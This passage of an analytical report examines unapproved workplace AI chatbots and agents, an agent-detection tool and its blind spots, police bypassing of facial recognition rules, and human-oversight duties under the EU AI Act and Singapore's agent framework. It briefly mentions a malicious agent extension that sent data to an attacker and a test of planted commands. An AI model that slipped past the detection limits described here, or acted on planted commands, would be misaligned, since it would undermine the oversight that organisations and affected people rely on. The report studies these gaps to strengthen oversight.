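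Most evidence that bans fail comes from consultants' stories. Christian Espinosa, who runs a cybersecurity company, told Caldwell about a client that banned its engineers from using ChatGPT and monitored them. About six weeks later, his team traced design documents to three engineers who were still using it through a personal account. Chris Kirksey, who runs a marketing agency for health care companies, described an organisation that banned its marketing and communications staff from using outside AI writing tools. Its replacement platform crashed regularly and added three approval steps per piece of content. Within a week, he said, everyone on the team had got round the ban, and six months later a spot check traced 34 published pieces to forbidden tools.

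Kirksey's case illustrates the compliance budget well, because the ban came with a large increase in the effort needed to obey it. But consultants hear about the bans that go wrong, because a company whose staff grumbled but complied would have no reason to hire one. In Espinosa's case, it is also unclear how many engineers had been using ChatGPT before. If it was thirty, a fall to three would be a success.

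Surveys that critics cite against bans can also be read as evidence that bans partly work. TechRadar reports that 46% of employees in research by Software AG would keep using unapproved tools after an explicit ban. UpGuard found that 45% of workers find workarounds to reach blocked applications. Both figures suggest that a ban might stop about half of the use, which would be a substantial effect, though people's predictions of their own behaviour are unreliable. Punishment doesn't seem rare. Of PagerDuty's respondents who had used forbidden AI, 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning. That would be about a third of all respondents who used AI for work, a share so high that some may have interpreted the question loosely.

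Of the 27 Australian organisations, only one reported no unapproved use, and it had blocked such tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. This is evidence for banning them before habits form, but the organisation would have reported the same thing if staff had switched to their phones, because companies usually can't see what staff do on personal devices. Several interviewees gave this lack of visibility as their reason for not banning AI. One said their preference was "not to block, it's to monitor, to understand, to educate".

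Organisations therefore often have to choose between reducing use and making it more visible. A ban makes sense where a leak would be very damaging and staff have little need for the tool. All the Australian organisations blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government advice, and staff could easily do without it because many similar tools existed. Some organisations supplied an approved tool first and then restricted the public ones. That order avoids the worst feature of Kirksey's case, though nobody seems to have compared the two orders systematically.

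### When the unapproved tool is an agent

An unapproved chatbot only answers questions, but an unapproved agent can read files, send messages and run programs with all the permissions of the employee who installed it. The company's systems generally record those actions as the employee's own. Companies can set limits on an approved agent even if users have turned off its approval prompts, but the employee alone decides whether an unapproved agent has any limits.

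Third-party extensions add to the risk. According to TechRadar, Cisco's security researchers tested the top-ranked extension for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and found that it was silently sending data to an attacker. An employee who installed it would have given a stranger access to their work files without making any other mistake.

Less obviously autonomous products can also introduce connections. Some of the outside services Parallel Learning discovered were note-taking tools that had asked for access to calendars and meetings. The Australian interviewees complained that suppliers switched on AI features in software their organisations had already approved. In one case, an AI analysis in an approved system revealed a colleague's pay, although the person who ran it had opened only what they were allowed to see.

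Sources disagree about how common unapproved agents are. None of the organisations that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied reported any, and interviewees described unapproved use as people chatting with AI. But a software vendor that examined nearly 10,000 developers' computers found that half had at least one server using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Canale and Soulis cite this as evidence that agents are spreading outside company inventories. Developers at software companies aren't typical office staff, and some of those servers will have been approved. Senior managers at a water company, though, can report only the agents they have noticed, and some had learned that staff were building their own AI search systems only when the staff wanted to share them.

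Canale and Soulis argue that agents could also make shadow IT grow faster, because an agent can write scripts and set up automated tasks that are themselves unapproved. They express this in a simple model. Suppose the number of unapproved items this month is *X*, the organisation retires a share *δ* of them each month, a share *φ* of them can create new items, and each of those creates *σ* new ones a month. If employees with unapproved agents, *A* in number, each add *ρ* items a month, then:

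**next month's items = (1 − δ + σφ) × X + ρ × A**

The total depends mainly on whether *σφ* exceeds *δ*. If every 100 existing items create 10 new ones a month and the organisation retires only 5, the total grows by at least 5% a month even if employees add none. If it retires 15, the total levels off. When every employee uses an unapproved agent and adds one item every two months, the total settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10), or 10 items per employee.

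Canale and Soulis acknowledge that these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often such items create others without a person's involvement, and the rate may be close to zero. If so, the model describes ordinary shadow IT, with people adding things faster. The model is more useful for showing that an organisation can't deliberately retire items it hasn't found.

### Finding unapproved agents

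Canale and Soulis sort the agents and related software that might be on a company's Windows computers into nine classes.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Coding agents that run from a command line | Claude Code, Codex |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop, the ChatGPT desktop application |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf |
| Agents and assistants inside ordinary code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline |
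| Programs that run AI models on the computer itself | Ollama, LM Studio |
| Browsers and browser extensions that act for the user | Perplexity Comet |
| Kits for building agents | CrewAI, AutoGen |
| Home-made agents | A short script that calls a model repeatedly and runs commands |
| Supporting infrastructure | Servers that connect models to tools, automated browsers |

They look for six kinds of evidence: the program's identity, what it is running, which services it connects to, what somebody has installed, its settings, and Windows' record of past activity. Claude Code left all six kinds on the test computer. A home-made agent left only two, a connection to a model and a program for running commands. Ordinary software inventories, which list installed products, would have missed it.

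Agents are hard to detect by behaviour because they act much like other software. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they do exactly the same things and differ only in the service they connect to, such as an AI model for one and a public software library for the other. A rule based only on behaviour must treat the twins alike, so it will either miss the agent or wrongly flag someone running an ordinary script.

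Their own program, Agent Detector, therefore checks both what a program does and which service it contacts. They tested it five times on one computer with 12 artificial agents and nine ordinary tasks, three of which were behavioural twins. In the table, an agent counts as caught, or a task as wrongly flagged, if that was the result in at least three runs.

| Method | Agents caught, of 12 | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged, of 9 |
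|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour only, narrower rule | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour only, broader rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, consistent with the argument, and also flagged a routine software installation. Agent Detector's perfect score is less certain. It caught two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and it caught 11 of the 12 agents when the test ran with administrator rights. Canale and Soulis also acknowledge that they had corrected the program after seeing it fail on some of these same cases. It raised no false alarms in nine tasks, but with so few tasks the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in three, which would be far too high for a company where ordinary programs vastly outnumber agents.

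Timing is a bigger practical weakness. Canale and Soulis designed the program to scan once an hour, but in the main test it scanned within seconds of each agent starting. When they scanned an agent that worked on and off at 40 random moments, the program detected it 15 times. It also missed all three cases they included to test its known limits, so a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that no agent is in use on that computer. The method also can't reach personal devices that the company doesn't manage.

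When Agent Detector finds unapproved tools, it doesn't block them but shows the employee a notice that lists them and links to the company's AI policy. The employee must tick a box to dismiss the notice, which reappears at every scan that still detects the agent. Canale and Soulis prefer this because they think that blocking tools before seeing what people use pushes those people to work where they are harder to see. The notice should help well-meaning employees who didn't know there was a policy, and they are the detector's main target.

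For anyone who decides to keep the agent, the notice becomes an hourly prompt with only one possible answer, much like the drug alerts that doctors learned to dismiss. The record of each tick shows which version of the text appeared under the employee's account, but not whether the employee read it. Canale and Soulis haven't tested the notices on a company's staff, so it is unknown how many people would remove the agent and how many would keep ticking the box.

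## Police facial recognition outside the approved procedure

Several American cities limit police use of facial recognition by law, whereas an office worker who uses a forbidden chatbot usually breaks only a company policy. A facial recognition mistake can also put an innocent person in jail. Officers have still found ways around the limits, often by having someone outside the department run the software.

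### What the approved procedure requires

Facial recognition software compares a face in a picture, such as a security camera still, with a database of mugshots or other photographs. It returns the people who look most similar, all of whom may be innocent. Police policies therefore usually treat a match as a lead that officers must confirm with independent evidence before they arrest anyone.

New Orleans adopted strict rules on police facial recognition after years of undisclosed use. Emails obtained by the ACLU of Louisiana, a civil liberties group, show that officers had been asking the state police to run searches since 2018, while city officials denied that the city used the technology. The city council banned it in December 2020, then lifted the ban in July 2022 as violent crime rose. According to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras*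 (2025), the 2022 ordinance allowed searches only for specific suspects in violent crimes and never as a general "surveillance tool". Officers had to send each image to a state-run centre in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The police also had to report the searches to the council.

The same state centre had been running the undisclosed searches, so an informal practice had become the official procedure, as Alter describes. The council had also planned to require a judge's approval for each search, but dropped this after the judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

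The approved procedure produced few results. Officers made 15 requests in the nine months from October 2022, according to figures compiled by a council consultant and published by Verite News (2023). They withdrew one, and the department refused another because it concerned identity fraud, which isn't a violent crime. The other 13 searches produced five possible matches, but police arrested none of the people the software had matched. The consultant called two of the five "bad matches", and in a third case the police arrested a different man. Investigators complained that the process took too long, according to a federally mandated audit of the department in 2023.

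### From searching to alerting

Project NOLA, a private non-profit founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, runs about 5,000 cameras on private property in the city. For more than a decade it gave detectives ordinary footage on request. In early 2023, by the Post's account, Lagarde began adding cameras that match faces against a watch list, and some officers installed an app that sent the matches to their phones. There are now about 200 of these cameras.

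| Step | 2022 ordinance | Project NOLA's live alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to look for | A detective looks for a specific suspect in a violent crime | Lagarde controls the watch list, and officers can't edit it |
| Starting the search | An officer sends in a still image | The cameras scan people as they walk past |
| Confirming the match | At least two trained examiners agree | The software sends a name and location, and officers quickly research the person on their way |
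| Reporting it | The department gives the council details of each search | None of the cases appeared in the department's reports to the council |

The ordinance allowed the software almost no autonomy, because it compared faces only when someone asked and two people judged the result. With the live alerts, the software searched for matches without a request and sent officers the names it found, and the officers' own judgement was the only check before an arrest.

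In one case from 2024, a detective investigating a snatched phone sent Lagarde stills from the city's cameras and asked for help finding the thief. Lagarde used software that recognises clothing to find better footage of the man, then facial recognition to find a possible name. The detective compared the man's appearance and tattoos with photographs on social media and obtained a warrant. Lagarde added him to the watch list, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and alerted the police, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft.

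The detective looked for other evidence, which many officers elsewhere did not do. But no examiner reviewed the match, and the police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not facial recognition. The Post learned what had happened partly from Project NOLA's Facebook page. A police sergeant told the newspaper that Lagarde sometimes overstated his technology's role and that the detective had asked only for video.

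Continuous scanning also produces mistakes that searches on request would not. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software wrongly flags one in 20,000 passers-by and the cameras scan 100,000 faces a day. Officers would then pursue about five innocent people a day, whereas the approved procedure involved 13 searches in nine months. The real error rate is unknown because neither the city nor Project NOLA has published a full list of cases.

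### How the police and the operator defend it

The city's top prosecutor, Jason Williams, argued that the police were only receiving tips. He told the Post that a call from Lagarde was "no different than Miss Johnson looking out of her window". A police spokesman said the department didn't "own, rely on, manage, or condone" officers' use of AI systems connected with the cameras.

The comparison with a neighbour is reasonable for unrequested tips, but not when an officer sends a photograph and asks who the person is, which police reports and emails show happened many times. Neighbours also don't keep a list of about 250 wanted faces and check everyone in the street against it. In NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), law professor Ryan Calo called the arrangement a "shell game" and worried that surveillance by private citizens would get round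 the constitutional limits on police tracking.

Lagarde says he focuses on felonies and asks for a case number when an agency requests a search. He also argues that his network is more accountable than a government one because the businesses that host the cameras can unplug them, but that protects the hosts more than the people being scanned. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher who has studied the network, says there is no process for adding people to the watch list, and that staff have added associates of arrested people after finding their pictures on social media.

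The strongest practical defence of bypassing the procedure is that it led to more arrests. Project NOLA claims that its face-matching cameras helped with at least 34 arrests, compared with one from the approved procedure. The claim can't be verified, and some of those arrests might have happened anyway. At least four people were charged only with nonviolent crimes, for which the ordinance didn't allow officers to use facial recognition.

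### The pause

Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, told Lagarde on 8 April 2025 to turn off the automatic alerts until she was sure they were legal. A captain had raised the problem in an internal review, and the Post had been requesting records since February. Kirkpatrick also began a review of how many officers had used the alerts and how often the matches were wrong.

The pause removed the app, but Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts and passed locations to the police by phone, text and email. In December Lagarde told NPR that he was still sending the department "unsolicited" tips. The alerts again went through a person before reaching officers, but that person worked for Lagarde and wasn't one of the state's examiners.

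Kirkpatrick never opposed facial recognition and asked the council to loosen the rules. Two council members proposed an ordinance to expand its use, but one of them withdrew it in August 2025 for further study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). A separate plan for a city-run system has stalled. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that people feared federal or state agencies would take it over. In her view, the city had "defaulted to a private model".

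Officers also seem to have kept using facial recognition. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails that Wollenweber obtained through public records requests. In November 2025, seven months into the pause, officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of people they wanted to find, and he told one detective that he had reactivated her account. Kirkpatrick's instruction had gone to the operator, and Wollenweber found no order telling officers to stop.

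Stanley works for the ACLU, which campaigns against the technology, but the emails are direct evidence of what officers did in November. The records stop that month, so his conclusion that officers were still doing it in April 2026 is an inference. When Wollenweber complained about the officers, the department dismissed the complaints, saying that sending the photographs wasn't a "use" of facial recognition. On that reading, the ordinance wouldn't cover any search that an officer asked an outsider to run.

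### Asking another police force

MacMillan (2024) reported that police in Austin and San Francisco, cities with outright bans on police use of facial recognition, had asked officers elsewhere to run searches for them.

Austin's ban, passed in 2020, covers "information obtained" from facial recognition as well as the software itself, and exceptions for imminent danger need the city manager's approval. But police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, had a subscription to Clearview AI, whose database contains billions of images taken from social media and other websites. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches from Leander, at least six of which they had explicitly requested.

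One Leander officer ran most of these searches, and his name spread among Austin's detectives. In December 2022, one detective wrote to him that the robbery unit had recommended him. The department says it never authorised the searches, which may well be true, but a whole unit seems to have known whom to ask.

In San Francisco, officers made at least five such requests after the city's ban took effect in 2019, and none produced a match. The department said the requests broke the law and that it hadn't authorised them, but the city imposed no consequences. The department wouldn't say whether it had disciplined anyone.

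Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, said officers used a subtler method, sending wanted notices with suspects' pictures to other forces, which might search the faces on their own initiative and send back a name. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Whether or not it happened, a ban on asking other forces for searches would be hard to enforce against this method. The director of a regional intelligence centre that serves the city's police told MacMillan that his analysts always pass on leads and would not withhold a potential murder suspect's name to respect another department's policy.

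Ricky Burgess, then a member of Pittsburgh's council, predicted the problem in 2020 when he called his city's ban "window dressing" because the state would go on running searches that the city couldn't control. That overstates the problem a little, since 13 results in Austin over 20 months is probably far fewer than a large department would get with its own subscription, though the newspaper could document only those 13.

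### Arrests on a match alone

Where facial recognition is legal, the most important safeguard is the independent evidence officers are supposed to find after a match. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 departments that used the technology, 40 of which shared records of arrests. The records from 17 of those departments lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Among the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of those arrests went against the department's own policy.

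Nearly two-thirds of the departments whose records could be checked had made arrests without corroborating a facial recognition match. The Post counted departments rather than arrests, so this figure doesn't show what share of arrests were unsupported. A department that failed to corroborate a few matches counts the same as one that never corroborated any. Departments with records good enough to check may also be more careful than the rest, or may have had more to find.

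Some officers treated the software's suggestion as fact. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". This is automation bias, which the European Union's AI Act names as a risk for the people who oversee AI systems.

Other officers checked matches in ways that were almost certain to confirm them. Under St. Louis policy, matches are "nonscientific" and shouldn't be the only basis for a decision. A detective there ran a facial recognition search on a blurry image of a man who had attacked a security guard. A hood and surgical mask hid part of the man's face. One of the results was Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene. Police showed his picture in a photo line-up to the guard, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. The guard first pointed to another man. A detective then encouraged him to picture the two men in a hat, and he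 chose Gatlin.

Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge later excluded the witness's identification, which until then had corroborated the facial recognition match on paper, and prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024.

Even a properly run line-up is weak confirmation of a facial recognition match. The software picked the person for looking like the culprit, and a witness who agrees is probably reacting to the same resemblance. Anthropic's test of planted commands had a similar problem, since the commands that got past the software were also more likely to get past people. An alibi or a fingerprint is better evidence because it doesn't depend on appearance.

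By January 2025 the Post knew of eight wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches. Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU in 2026, list 14. The Post included Jason Vernau, whom the software had correctly identified as a bank customer but who had committed no fraud. The ACLU leaves him out, so the two lists together contain at least 15 cases. In at least seven of the ACLU's cases, police built a line-up around the person the software suggested.

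These numbers are small compared with the thousands of departments that may use the technology, but they are a minimum because cases can take years to emerge. Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list, was arrested in 2021.

Her case also shows that when a match passes between organisations, the recipients may not be told that it came from software. Someone had withdrawn money fraudulently from bank branches in Maryland. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told the first police force that the identification came from software, but not who had run it. The other two forces heard only that somebody had "recognized" her. Detectives compared the photographs, thought they looked similar and obtained warrants.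 Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

Detroit has tried to close this gap. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested, the city agreed that officers would no longer seek a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a line-up. Indiana has passed a similar law. Neither list includes a Detroit arrest after February 2023, but cases take time to emerge, so this is only weak evidence that the rule works.

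### What the official records left out

The city council had required reports so that it could judge how the New Orleans Police Department (NOPD) used facial recognition. In July 2023 those reports showed 13 searches and no arrests. Council member Leslie Harris concluded that the technology was "not one of NOPD's main crime fighting tools". By then, Project NOLA's cameras had been matching faces for months. The figures may have been accurate for the approved procedure, but they misled the council about what officers were doing.

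A hospital can compare its scanning log with what an observer sees on the ward. The council had no such second source, because the alerts went from a private company's cameras to officers' phones. Defence lawyers have a similar problem. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, told the Post that Project NOLA doesn't have to share information about its matches, though it could be critical evidence in court. Elsewhere, police often write only that a suspect "has been identified", and seven states have laws that explicitly require police or prosecutors to disclose the use of facial recognition.

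San Francisco police must list their use of surveillance technology in an annual report, and that report disclosed the five forbidden requests. In Austin, such requests came to light only through records requests and leaked documents. A reporting duty can therefore expose searches by outsiders if it covers them and the department answers honestly.

A public draft revision of the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* would require officers to log every search, including those run through "any outside entity", with the name of the supervisor who approved it. It would also require independent evidence before an arrest, and a match plus a line-up would not be enough. But the draft would let officers use facial recognition to find people with outstanding warrants for listed crimes, which is much of what the live alerts did.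 And if the department still holds that emailing Lagarde a photograph isn't a use of facial recognition, officers could leave those searches out of the log.

Local rules will also have to cover a new supplier of facial recognition, the federal government. In June 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported on a federal document outlining plans to give local police the facial recognition technology that immigration agents use. A city council that wanted to know how its officers used that app might have to ask the federal government.

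## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and Singapore's agent framework

The European Union's AI Act and Singapore's framework for AI agents cover far more organisations and kinds of AI than the New Orleans ordinance on facial recognition, which applied to a single city. Both identify automation bias as a danger, but both depend on a person noticing when the AI is wrong. The Act is binding law, while Singapore's framework is voluntary guidance.

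### Risk categories and dates in the AI Act

European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, describes how the Act bans some AI practices, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, requires openness about certain others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest unregulated. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The Act exempts listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people, so software that ranks job applicants is high-risk.

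The EU AI Act's risk categories depend mainly on what a system is for. Software that suggests candidates to a recruiter and software that rejects them without human review are both high-risk, although the second is allowed far more autonomy. Autonomy matters only within the high-risk category, where Article 14 requires oversight measures to match a system's risks and level of autonomy.

The oversight duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the law firm Garrigues. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

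The delay came partly because Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for writing the technical standards. The law presumes that a system built to an official standard complies, so the standards will largely settle what counts as adequate oversight. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time.

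### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. Article 14, which is mainly about design, requires providers to build each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of their own automation bias.

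Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on AI tools for human resources, calls effective human oversight a critical safeguard against biased algorithms.

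Most of this concerns what an overseer is able to do. A recruiter can be competent, trained and free to overrule the software, and still accept every ranking without reading it. Neither article sets a share of outputs that someone must examine, or explicitly requires a test of how many errors the overseer catches. The Act comes closest to requiring people to check outputs for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, much as in New Orleans, though EU or national law can waive this for the police.

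Even a diligent overseer may have no clear standard to check against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers have to protect fundamental rights, so a recruiter can't just compare a hiring tool's accuracy with the figure its provider promised. The recruiter has to apply EU discrimination law, which has relied on context and judges' intuition more than on statistics. Checking a drug against a doctor's order has a clear answer, but two careful recruiters can disagree about who deserved an interview. It is therefore hard to establish whether a recruiter agreed with the software out of automation bias or because the ranking was defensible.

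### A chatbot that the employer doesn't know about

Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 applications into a personal chatbot account, asks for the best 20 and tells nobody. The Act has no specific rule for concealed use, and its general rules leave it unclear who is responsible.

If a chatbot's maker never offered it for recruitment, the maker probably doesn't have the duties of a high-risk system's provider, because the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies. But under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on those duties. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists this among the ways that deployers can acquire them. By contrast, under the British regulator's approach to AI scribes, doctors' misuse of a scribe doesn't in itself change its classification.

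Read literally, Article 25 could make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with duties to document and test it and to design its oversight. No employer could do this for a chatbot that it doesn't control or know about. Lawyers could also dispute whether typing a request is enough to change a system's purpose. These duties aren't in force, so no court has settled the point.

It is also unclear who the deployer would be. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system "under its authority" for professional purposes. The employer could argue that a tool it never approved wasn't under its authority. The applicant could reply that the recruiter was filling the employer's vacancy during working hours. The applicant's argument seems stronger, because an employer could otherwise avoid its duties by not asking which tools its staff use. If the employer's argument succeeded,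 the recruiter might personally be the deployer, since the definition includes individuals.

Other laws already protect the applicant. EU discrimination law covers the hiring decision whatever tool the recruiter used, and data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. A recruiter who forwards the chatbot's 20 names without reviewing them leaves very little of the decision to a person. A violation is hard to prove, though, because the employer has no record of the chatbot and the applicant has no reason to suspect that one was used.

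### Singapore's limits and checkpoints

Singapore's digital ministry launched its guidance on AI agents in January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that wrote it, revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The current version is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

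IMDA assesses an agent by what could go wrong and how likely that is. It considers the kind of work, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how much it decides for itself. For autonomy, IMDA condenses Feng and colleagues' five levels into four, from an agent that proposes every action to one that a person only observes.

Singapore's framework recommends limiting what an agent can do before relying on people to monitor it. The agent should have only the tools and data its task needs. Software should block access to the rest, because an agent can forget or bypass limits set only in its instructions. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a responsible person, department or supervising agent and listed in a central register. As a rule of thumb, an agent should never have more access than the person it acts for.

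One of IMDA's case studies describes a complete tier system. Dayos, which sells business automation software, lets an agent handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the employee who made it; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
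| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

Scoring whether review is realistic is a good idea, because an organisation can then see that a check would be meaningless before creating it. However, Dayos wrote the account itself, and reports its savings on software licences but no error rates.

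For actions that need approval, IMDA recommends checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible steps and when an agent behaves unusually. Users can add their own, such as approving any purchase over a certain amount. Requests should be short and make the risk clear, and reviewers could be required to justify high-risk approvals in writing. If no reviewer is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default. The Shanghai hospital's prescription software instead let prescriptions through when a pharmacist didn't answer in time.

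IMDA also recommends auditing the reviewers. An organisation can track how often they reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, and very quick responses may mean that they are tired or trust the agent too much. The organisation can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. The May version added the advice on override rates and response times.

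Some of the examples leave gaps that these audits might miss. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language, which should help users judge commands they otherwise couldn't. But once a user approves a shell command, the approval is permanent for that project or command. CodeBuddy can ask again if a similar command looks suspicious, so the user depends on software to detect when the old approval no longer fits. An override rate would cover only the requests that still reached a person.

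### A screening agent under both sets of rules

An agent that screens job applicants falls under both texts, with different consequences.

| Question | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the agent need extra care? | Recruitment is on the list of high-risk purposes | The organisation judges the risk from the agent's work, access and autonomy |
| Who arranges the oversight? | The provider builds the means, and the deployer assigns the people | The organisation deploying the agent, which should settle its suppliers' duties by contract |
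| When must a person step in? | No fixed point, but someone must be able to overrule or stop the agent | At checkpoints the organisation chooses |
| What does that person need? | Competence, training, authority and support | Relevant expertise, training in how the agent fails, and clear requests |
| How would the organisation notice weak oversight? | By monitoring the system and keeping its logs | From override rates, response times and audits |
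| When does it apply? | From 2 December 2027, as law | Now, as voluntary guidance |

X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, puts its checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. Recruiters see each candidate's score and the reasons for the ranking. Their training covers cases the agent tends to misjudge, such as people with unusual careers. These measures are sensible and would also help a European employer meet its duties under Article 26. But IMDA also warns in the framework that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so a recruiter who reads a plausible reason may still not know why a candidate scored badly.

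The applicants the agent rejects are a harder problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 people apply, the agent shortlists 40, and the recruiter reads all 40 and removes four. The override rate is 10%, and the response times look reasonable. But if the agent wrongly rejected 20 strong candidates among the other 460, the recruiter never sees them. A checkpoint at shortlisting would catch this only if it included some rejected applications, and X0PA's description doesn't mention including any. Under the Act, the recruiter must be able to reverse a rejection, but that doesn't help a candidate whose application nobody opens.

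A person could read a random tenth of the rejected applications without seeing the agent's scores. In this example, the sample of 46 would contain two of the 20 strong candidates on average, with about a 12% chance of containing none. Reading 46 extra applications takes much less time than reading 460, and it would show roughly how often the agent rejects strong candidates.

### The evidence against relying on a named person

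*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes from existing research that people can't reliably do the job the policies give them. Green argues that the policies create a "false sense of security", which makes agencies readier to adopt flawed algorithms, and that they help agencies and suppliers avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

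Green's review covers government algorithms and predates today's agents, so it is indirect evidence about a company's hiring software. The assumption he criticised has since become more common. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a person in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

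The European Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested the assumption on hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, give the results and recommendations. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the experiment step by step:

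1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. They also received money that tripled in value and decided how much to return, which stood in for repaying a loan.
2. The researchers trained models to predict from personal details which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less. The "fair" models left out both.
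3. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants, 12 times. They had either no AI (460 people), advice from a fair model (474) or advice from a generic model (477). Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with a generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. This warning was more specific than Article 14's general reference to awareness of automation bias.

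Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and their own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it.

However, even when the model's overall grades for two applicants were two points apart, participants chose the one it preferred only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model. The conference paper therefore describes their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The generic model's bias still affected their decisions.

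This shows how IMDA's override rate can mislead. An auditor who saw reviewers depart from the AI in nearly half of cases would rightly conclude that they were thinking for themselves, but they weren't correcting the fault that mattered. Some overrides also made decisions worse, because participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own prejudices.

The experiment is less conclusive about real recruitment. Adding up numbers isn't much like a job, and the pay rewarded participants for picking good performers, not for being fair. They made each choice themselves with advice from an AI, whereas someone approving an agent's finished shortlist might defer to the AI more. They had no training, and nobody reviewed their decisions. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness and wanted clearer guidance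 on when to overrule AI. The group is small, but their answers suggest that an overseer with the authority to object may still see objecting as disloyal.

### The case for the rules

Defenders of the Act can reply that nobody has tested what it requires. Article 26 requires competence, training, authority, support, monitoring and logs, and the experiment's participants had little of this beyond professional experience. The experiment is good evidence that putting a person beside an AI doesn't prevent discrimination, but weaker evidence about well-run oversight. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, similarly describes human oversight alone as insufficient and recommends training, clear guidance on overriding the AI, and continuous monitoring of the results.

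The defence is even stronger for Singapore's framework, because IMDA doesn't rely mainly on the approver. But the framework is voluntary, and its case studies come from companies describing their own good practice. None of the three on human accountability includes an override rate or a figure for how often reviewers caught mistakes.

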